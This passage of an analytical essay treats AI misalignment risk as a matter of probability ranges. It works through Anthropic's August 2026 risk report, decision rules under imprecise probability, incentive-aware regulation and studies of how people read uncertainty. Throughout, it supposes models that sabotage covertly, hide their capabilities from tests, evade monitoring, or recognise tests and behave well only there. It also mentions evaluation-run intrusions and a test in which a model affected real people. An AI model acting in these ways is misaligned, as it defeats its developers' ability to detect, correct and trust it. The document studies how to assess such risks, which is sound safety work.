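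But the disbelief of 0.05 is only half the error rate on real roads, because the clean test images still count at full weight. If roads differ from the test images, the developer should discount the older evidence or drop it. Making that decision requires information about the roads, not just a formula. The imprecise beta model had the same exchangeability problem.

Subjective logic seems to be a good choice for a component whose errors somebody can see and count. It fits a case about covert sabotage less well, because unnoticed sabotage would be counted as a success. It also needs a base rate and usually an assumption of independence, and it belongs to the family of methods that did badly in the NASA study. One of the methods for which Graydon and Holloway found a counterexample combined Jøsang's opinions with beta distributions, as the detector's opinion does. The newer methods therefore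 need the validation that the older ones lacked.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Anthropic's February assessment of Opus 4.6 rated it "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also notes. The August report concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, "Model 2". It is structured more explicitly than the February report, so probability ranges can be carried through its argument.

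Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides the risk it analyses in detail into three terms:

- Known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

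Each term is the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi points out that this is an accounting identity, true whatever the numbers are. Because the factors are conditional on one another, multiplying them doesn't assume independence. The factors are hard to estimate, and Anthropic describes them mostly in words.

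The following ranges are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic. Harm is measured in catastrophes, so an expected harm of 0.01 is equivalent to a 1% chance of one. For the first and third terms, Anthropic's claims cover the probability and the harm together.

| Factor | Anthropic's claim | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| Known: expected harm before safeguards | Low | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Known: fraction not prevented | Likely to be mitigated | 0.1 to 0.3 |
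| Pervasive: probability | Very unlikely | 0.001 to 0.02 |
| Pervasive: harm if it occurs | No separate claim | 0.1 to 1 |
| Pervasive: fraction not prevented | Somewhat likely to be mitigated | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent: expected harm before safeguards | Low | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Context-dependent: fraction not prevented | Likely to be mitigated | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives 0.0001 to 0.003 each for known and context-dependent misalignment, and 0.00003 to 0.01 for pervasive misalignment. These add up to a total of 0.00023 to 0.016, and the upper end is about 70 times the lower end.

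Most of that width comes from pervasive misalignment, even though Anthropic considers it very unlikely. We can find the factor that matters most by fixing each one at its lower end and seeing how far the upper total falls. Fixing the probability of pervasive misalignment lowers the total from 0.016 to 0.0065. Fixing the harm lowers it to 0.007, and fixing the fraction not prevented lowers it to 0.012. None of the remaining factors has a larger effect than the fraction not prevented.

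The probability is the most important factor here, but only narrowly, and Anthropic doesn't rate the second most important factor in any of its eight main claims. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean at most 1% would find the two equally important. More evidence about safeguards against known misalignment, which Anthropic's report discusses for many pages, would narrow the total much less.

### The premise that the factors share

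The ranges so far assume that Anthropic is right in its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such capabilities would let a model deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence that Anthropic would detect. If the models can't misbehave covertly, the lack of alarming evidence is a good sign that they aren't severely misaligned, and monitoring will probably catch any misalignment they do have. Both inferences fail if the models can misbehave covertly. thezvi notes that Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail along with the first, and Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first among the assessment's limitations.

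Suppose the models do have strong covert capabilities. For pervasive misalignment, let the probability be between 0.05 and 0.3, the harm between 0.1 and 1 as before, and the fraction not prevented between 0.5 and 1. For each of the other two terms, let the expected harm be between 0.01 and 0.1, and the fraction not prevented between 0.5 and 1. The total is then between 0.0125 and 0.5.

If "unlikely" means a probability between 5% and 20%, the overall range is

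from 0.95 × 0.00023 + 0.05 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.0008
to 0.8 × 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11.

The upper bound has risen sevenfold, and almost 90% of it comes from the case where the first claim is false. To keep the upper bound below 0.02, Anthropic would have to be more than 99% confident that the models lack strong covert capabilities.

An analyst could easily miss part of this by adding the doubt to each factor separately. At the upper end, the probability of pervasive misalignment would become 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.076, and the fraction not prevented would become 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Their product, with a harm of 1, is about 0.046. But the two factors get worse in the same circumstances, so the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068. Making the same mistake in all three terms gives an upper total of 0.07 instead of 0.11. Shared dependence helped when seven claims had to hold together,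 but it is a disadvantage here because one failure makes harm both more likely and harder to prevent.

thezvi makes a similar objection without numbers. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. But that misalignment is by definition something Anthropic has failed to detect, and undetected misalignment is unlikely to have met an effective response. On this view, the illustrative range of 0.3 to 0.5 is too low even before any doubt about the first claim.

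The evidence for the first claim comes largely from tests, which suggest that the models are bad at reasoning out of sight and at concealing what they do. But a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to hide them from the tests. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, because Anthropic found the intrusions it disclosed in July only by searching old evaluation runs. That is a good reason to distrust the monitoring, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in those intrusions, so they don't show that the models have covert skills. Also, when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations.

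Anthropic allows for some of this uncertainty in its rating. It says its claims support "very low" for the three terms together, but it settles on "low" because of increased uncertainty. This is a reasonable precaution, and thezvi agrees with it. But a single label can't show why the rating changed. A reader who compares February's "very low" with August's "low" might conclude that Anthropic had found more danger, when the stated reason is that it had become less sure. A range could show the difference, because greater uncertainty would raise its upper end and leave its lower end roughly where it was.

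thezvi also observes that the total could not have been "very low" in any case. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which lies outside the three terms, as "low", and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Misalignment that causes harm in ways Anthropic hasn't thought of is also outside them. Anthropic again lists eight pathways to catastrophe, and claims that this list is sufficient. thezvi disagrees, because Anthropic prepared its defences with the same eight pathways in mind, so success against them says little about an unexpected ninth.

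Outside reviewers could test the ranges as well as the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment assessment on METR's behalf, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor wording changes during Anthropic's review but did not change their conclusions. A future reviewer could give a lower and an upper figure for each factor, starting with the probability that the models have strong covert capabilities.

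## Deciding and communicating with a range

A developer needs more than a lower and an upper probability to decide whether to release a model. Suppose release would bring a gain of 1 unit and a catastrophe would bring a loss of 200 units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected net value of release is 1 − 200p, compared with 0 for withholding the model. Release is therefore better when p is below 0.005.

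Reviewers A and B put the probability that the model is a saboteur at 0.5% and 5.5%. Suppose both also accept that a saboteur would cause a catastrophe with probability between 2% and 36%, and that an honest model would not cause one. Then p ranges from 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 to 0.055 × 0.36 ≈ 0.02, so the expected value of release ranges from 0.98 down to −3.

### Rules for acting on a range

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing with a credal set. The table applies them to the release decision and adds the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases.

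| Rule | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin (worst case) | Picks the option with the highest minimum expected value | Withhold |
| Gamma-maximax (best case) | Picks the option with the highest maximum expected value | Release |
| Hurwicz | Picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two | Depends on the weight |
| E-admissibility | Keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the range | Both stay open |
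| Maximality | Rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability | Both stay open |
| Interval dominance | Rejects an option only if its maximum is below another option's minimum | Both stay open |

Under the Hurwicz rule with a weight w on the worst case, release is worth −3w + 0.98(1 − w), which is positive only if w is below about 0.25. Because the expected value is linear in p, applying the rule is equivalent to using the single probability 0.0001 + 0.0199w. The range covers a factor of 200, so the choice of a best guess within it can determine the decision. A weight of one half gives the midpoint, about 0.01, and the developer withholds. A developer who prefers the geometric midpoint, about 0.0014, would release.

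E-admissibility and maximality agree here when there are two options, but they can disagree when there is a third. Suppose the developer could make a limited release with a fifth of the gain and a quarter of the danger, for an expected value of 0.2 − 50p. The limited release is not E-admissible, because at any single probability either full release or withholding does better. But it is still permissible under maximality, because neither alternative does better at every probability. At p = 0.02 the limited release is worth −0.8 and full release −3, while at p = 0.0001 the limited release is worth 0.195 and withholding 0.

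Keeping it may not be the best hedge. If the developer could offer the full model to a random 22.5% of customers, and gain and danger shrank in proportion, the expected value would be 0.225 − 45p, which is higher than 0.2 − 50p for every p. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues confirm Walley's earlier result that the two rules coincide when all such mixtures are available and the credal set is closed.

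The worst-case rule usually gives an answer, but the answer doesn't show how much anyone knows. A developer who uses it withholds the model whether the range for p is 0 to 1 or 0.0001 to 0.0051. Troffaes notes that under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, the set of acceptable options can shrink but never grow as the credal set shrinks. In his example of six bets on a coin with a 28% to 70% chance of heads, these rules leave three, four and five bets respectively, while the worst-case rule leaves one.

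The worst-case rule also conflicts with the independence principle of ordinary expected utility. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, the probability of a claim is between 0.25 and 0.75. One ticket pays 1 if the claim is true, another pays 1 if it is false, and a third always pays 0.4. The first two each have a minimum expected value of 0.25, so someone who uses the worst-case rule takes the third. But a fair coin toss between the first two has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the claim's probability, so the same person would prefer the toss to the third ticket, even though they rank the third ticket above either ticket the toss could give them. E-admissibility respects independence, though it leaves more decisions open and permits the refusals in Elga's pair of bets.

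None of these faults seems serious enough to rule out a worst-case policy for a single release decision. They are stronger reasons not to apply it mechanically to a long series of decisions, where it can also lead people to refuse free information.

### Moving the dispute

One objection is that a range that includes the threshold only moves the dispute from the probability to the decision rule. A developer who wants to release can accept the range and reject the worst-case rule, and a critic can do the reverse.

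Separating the two disputes is still useful. On A's view of the tests, p lies between 0.0001 and 0.0018, and every rule in the table favours release. On B's view, p lies between 0.0011 and 0.02, and the rules give different answers. Evaluators can investigate the factual question of whether a saboteur would have recognised the tests. The developer's board or a regulator should decide how cautious to be. Separating the disputes does little good if the developer picks the rule after seeing the range. A regulator could prevent this by announcing the rule beforehand.

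Another objection is that a worst-case rule can block every release. It stops any release whose upper probability exceeds 0.005, and clean tests may never bring the upper probability that low if the model could be concealing dangerous behaviour during testing. The rule's answer can also change once the developer counts the dangers of withholding. Suppose withholding would let a less careful competitor take the market, which would raise the probability of an equally large catastrophe by as much as 0.02. The worst-case expected value of withholding is then −4, and the rule favours release. A developer could therefore reach almost any conclusion by listing the dangers of one option more thoroughly than those of the other.

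### Ignorance and tail risk

Someone may be cautious because the probabilities are unknown, or because the worst outcomes are terrible even when the probabilities are known. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with a separate setting for each reason. The first controls how well a distribution must fit the data to stay in the credal set, and the second controls how much weight the worst outcomes get, using conditional value at risk (the average loss in the worst x% of cases). The method then minimises the worst case over the credal set.

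In the release example, suppose the developer knows that p is exactly 0.0001 but judges release by the worst 1% of cases. Catastrophes make up 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of those cases, so their average value is 1 − 200 × 0.01 = −1, and the developer withholds the model despite knowing p exactly. A second developer, who cares only about the overall average but whose range for p reaches 0.02, also withholds under the worst-case rule. More testing might change the second developer's decision, but the first would need a safer model or a less severe worst outcome.

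Löhr and colleagues tested their method on a simulated driving task. A short route had a better average reward than a detour but led to a crash in about 27% of drives, and the training data included only a few observations of its dangerous sections. The agent with credal sets never crashed. An agent that maximised expected reward from point estimates always took the short route. An agent that was averse to tail risk but relied on point estimates also took it while the danger was under-observed, because with no crash on record it estimated the chance of one as zero.

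A developer would make that mistake by treating 300 clean tasks as proof that sabotage never happens. But the short route in this task really was dangerous, so the perfect record doesn't show how long the cautious agent would avoid a safe one. In image classification, the method matched or beat the alternatives on the worst cases and gave up little average performance. The method depends on how well the network's internal representation of an input shows which training examples are similar. A model that recognises tests might make test and deployment inputs look more alike to an auditor than they are.

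### Incentives to widen or narrow the range

The range that best serves a developer's interests depends on how the reader will use it. If a regulator applies the worst-case rule, the developer gains from reporting a narrow range with its top just below 0.005. If the regulator can block a release only when the whole range is above 0.005, the developer gains from reporting a wide range, and "0 to 1" would always pass. If the rule allows either decision when the range includes 0.005, and the developer has the final say, reporting any such range lets the developer do what it already wanted.

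*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which AI providers know more about their systems than the regulator does. In its model, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value depends on test results. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to expect no profit and every compliant one to have a profitable licence available. The paper proves that a scheme can achieve both aims if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set, meaning a closed, convex set. Here the credal set describes prohibited behaviour rather than anyone's uncertainty.

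Convexity is necessary because providers can mix models. Suppose a checklist requires a failure rate below 2% on both a cyber test and a biology test. One model fails 3% of the cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks, and another does the reverse. Both are non-compliant. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability fails 1.5% of the tasks on each test and passes, without improving either model. If the regulator bans such mixtures, it must also turn away an honest provider whose single model fails 1.5% on each test, because the mixture and the single model have the same test results.

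A checklist like this therefore can't achieve both aims. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing it with a weighted average. Both models and their mixture have an average failure rate of 1.5% over the two tests, so all three fail if the average must be below 1%. But a provider can then offset a poor result in biology with a good one in cyber, which a regulator may not want when either failure could be catastrophic.

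One of their schemes makes the provider bet on its own compliance. Suppose the regulator requires a model to sabotage fewer than 1% of tasks. With the largest bet allowed, the licence is initially worth the fee, each clean task multiplies its value by 1/0.99, and a single act of sabotage makes it worthless. If the model sabotages exactly 1% of tasks, the expected multiplier per task is 0.99 × 1/0.99 = 1, so the provider can't expect to profit. After 300 clean tasks the licence is worth about 20 times the fee, unless the regulator has set a lower cap.

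Bets like this make it costly for a developer to claim a low failure rate that it doesn't believe. They would not catch a model that behaves well only in tests, since its provider would still collect the full amount. The scheme also rewards a developer for true claims about the failure rate, but not for honestly stating how uncertain it is about that rate. Any single score has this problem.

### How ranges affect trust

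Developers may fear that publishing a range will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Some participants read only a figure, such as a UK unemployment total of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a verbal caveat that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

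Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03). The caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range made the unemployment rate seem 0.19 standard deviations less certain but did not significantly change trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

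The same pattern appeared in a much larger sample. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly lowered trust in the source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges had no significant effect on trust, whether the number was for current deaths or a forecast.

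These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to publish ranges, with two caveats. In one of the 2020 experiments, showing a range without a central estimate lowered trust in the number by about a third of a standard deviation. In another, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers of "0.0001 to 0.02" may therefore notice the uncertainty but not how large it is. A report can help by also giving the threshold, so readers can see that the range extends to both sides of it.

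The experiments also used official statistics based on measurements, whereas a range for an AI catastrophe comes largely from judgment, so readers might reasonably trust it less. Gaining their trust is also the wrong goal if the number is poor.

### How readers understand "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches fixed meanings to its probability words. "Unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers what probability sentences using these words were meant to convey. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median answer for "very unlikely" was 33%. When the range appeared next to the words, the median was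 17%, still above the IPCC's 10% limit. Across the four main terms, the share of answers outside the IPCC's definitions fell from 53% to 41%.

A table of definitions helped much less. About half the participants placed "very unlikely" entirely outside the panel's range, whether or not they could consult the table (52% and 51%). So if a developer defines "very low" in an appendix, many readers will probably still use their own definition.

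In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues found that people in 25 samples from 24 countries also interpreted the terms as too close to 50%. The public read "very unlikely" as 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Putting numbers next to the words again helped, and according to Fordham University it doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

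These studies did not test the phrase "very low but not negligible", which Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, and readers of technical risk reports may interpret such phrases better than the public does. But the phrase has no published range. A reader who took "very low" to mean 17% would put the value of release in the example at −33, while one who took it to mean 1 in 10,000 would put it at 0.98. Even readers who understood the climate scale perfectly could not decide on release from the term "exceptionally unlikely", because it covers everything below 1% and so includes probabilities on both sides of the 0.005 threshold. A scale for AI catastrophes would need several more terms at the bottom.

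Vague words can also hide disagreement between experts. Budescu and colleagues point out that verbal terms let the panel's authors agree on wording despite their differences. Anthropic and METR likewise agreed on "very low but not negligible", but they may have had different probabilities in mind.

### Imprecise and conflicting experts

A range of 0.5% to 5.5% could mean that two reviewers both accept the whole range, or that one says 0.5% and the other says 5.5%. *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) calls the first case imprecise ambiguity and the second conflict ambiguity, and tests whether American insurers treat them differently. When setting premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires, the insurers charged more under either kind of ambiguity than when the probability of a loss was well specified. For floods and hurricanes,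 they tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when experts agreed on a range, but for fires they tended to charge less.

These insurers therefore responded to the source of a range as well as to its ends. The reversal for fires makes it hard to predict which kind of range would worry a regulator more. Floods and hurricanes are closer to an AI catastrophe, though, because they can cause many losses at once. A safety report that gives only the two ends omits the source, which the insurers found relevant.

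### Likelihood and confidence as separate scales

The climate panel also separates the likelihood of a finding from its confidence in that finding. Likelihood is a probability, while confidence is a verbal rating of the evidence and expert agreement. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* gives the example of a US government climate report in the same style, which calls an increase in extreme heat "virtually certain" and adds "high confidence". Anthropic's February report likewise stated its confidence separately from its risk rating.

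This practice meets Aven's demand that a probability come with an assessment of the knowledge behind it. But the panel gives no rule for combining the two scales, and a decision-maker needs one. The reviewer described earlier was 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe was about 1 in 2,000 and otherwise put it at 1 in 20. A report might call this "exceptionally unlikely, high confidence". A developer who used only the 1 in 2,000 would value release at 0.9, but the reviewer's overall probability of 0.00545 gives a value of about −0.09. The doubt expressed by the confidence rating changes the decision, though a reader could easily treat it as minor.

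Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, criticizes the likelihood scale because its categories overlap, so that an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and because its extreme categories are much narrower than in ordinary speech. With boundaries based on ordinary usage, about 40% of answers in the Australian and British samples matched the definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own boundaries. Adopting these boundaries would make the scale worse for AI catastrophes, because "very unlikely" would then cover even higher probabilities.

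Some organisations have removed the overlap. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, on which "likely" means 66–100% for the panel, 66–90% for EFSA and 60–90% for NATO. EFSA notes in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that the research literature consistently criticises using verbal terms alone, partly because people overestimate low probabilities. According to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, the panel has also amended its guidelines, partly in response to the 2009 study.

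Budescu recommends keeping the probability words but always giving a numerical range with them, and narrowing the range when the evidence allows. In the 2009 experiment, participants who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. Budescu and colleagues also ask authors to define the event precisely and to explain where the uncertainty comes from and whether research could reduce it. They criticise the phrase "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation as ambiguous, and "catastrophe" and "sabotage" need definitions at least as much.

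### A sample statement

A report on the model with 300 clean tests could follow this advice by giving the range next to the threshold, listing the assumptions that produce it and keeping the reviewers' disagreement visible. It could also name the finding that would change the decision. If everything else stays the same, the upper probability of catastrophe falls below 0.005 once the probability that a saboteur would recognise the tests is below about 8%. The statement might read:

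> The model sabotaged none of 300 test tasks. The reviewers put the probability that it is a saboteur between 0.5% and 5.5%, and the probability that its release would lead to a catastrophe, as defined in this report, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50. The expected benefits of release outweigh the expected harms only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 200, so the evidence does not settle the decision. Both ranges assume a 10% probability before testing that the model is a saboteur, and that a saboteur unaware of the tests would sabotage 1% of tasks, independently of one another. The range for catastrophe also assumes that a saboteur would cause one with a probability of 2% to 36%. These assumptions are judgments, not measured frequencies. If a saboteur unaware of the tests sabotaged only 1 task in 1,000, the probability that the model is a saboteur would be at least 7.6%, which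 is above the range. Reviewer A assumes that a saboteur would not have recognised the tests, which gives 0.5%. Reviewer B thinks a saboteur is as likely as not to have recognised them, which gives 5.5%. They read the same transcripts, so their opinions are not independent evidence, and this report does not average them. Evidence that the probability of recognition is below 8% would bring the whole range for catastrophe below 1 in 200.
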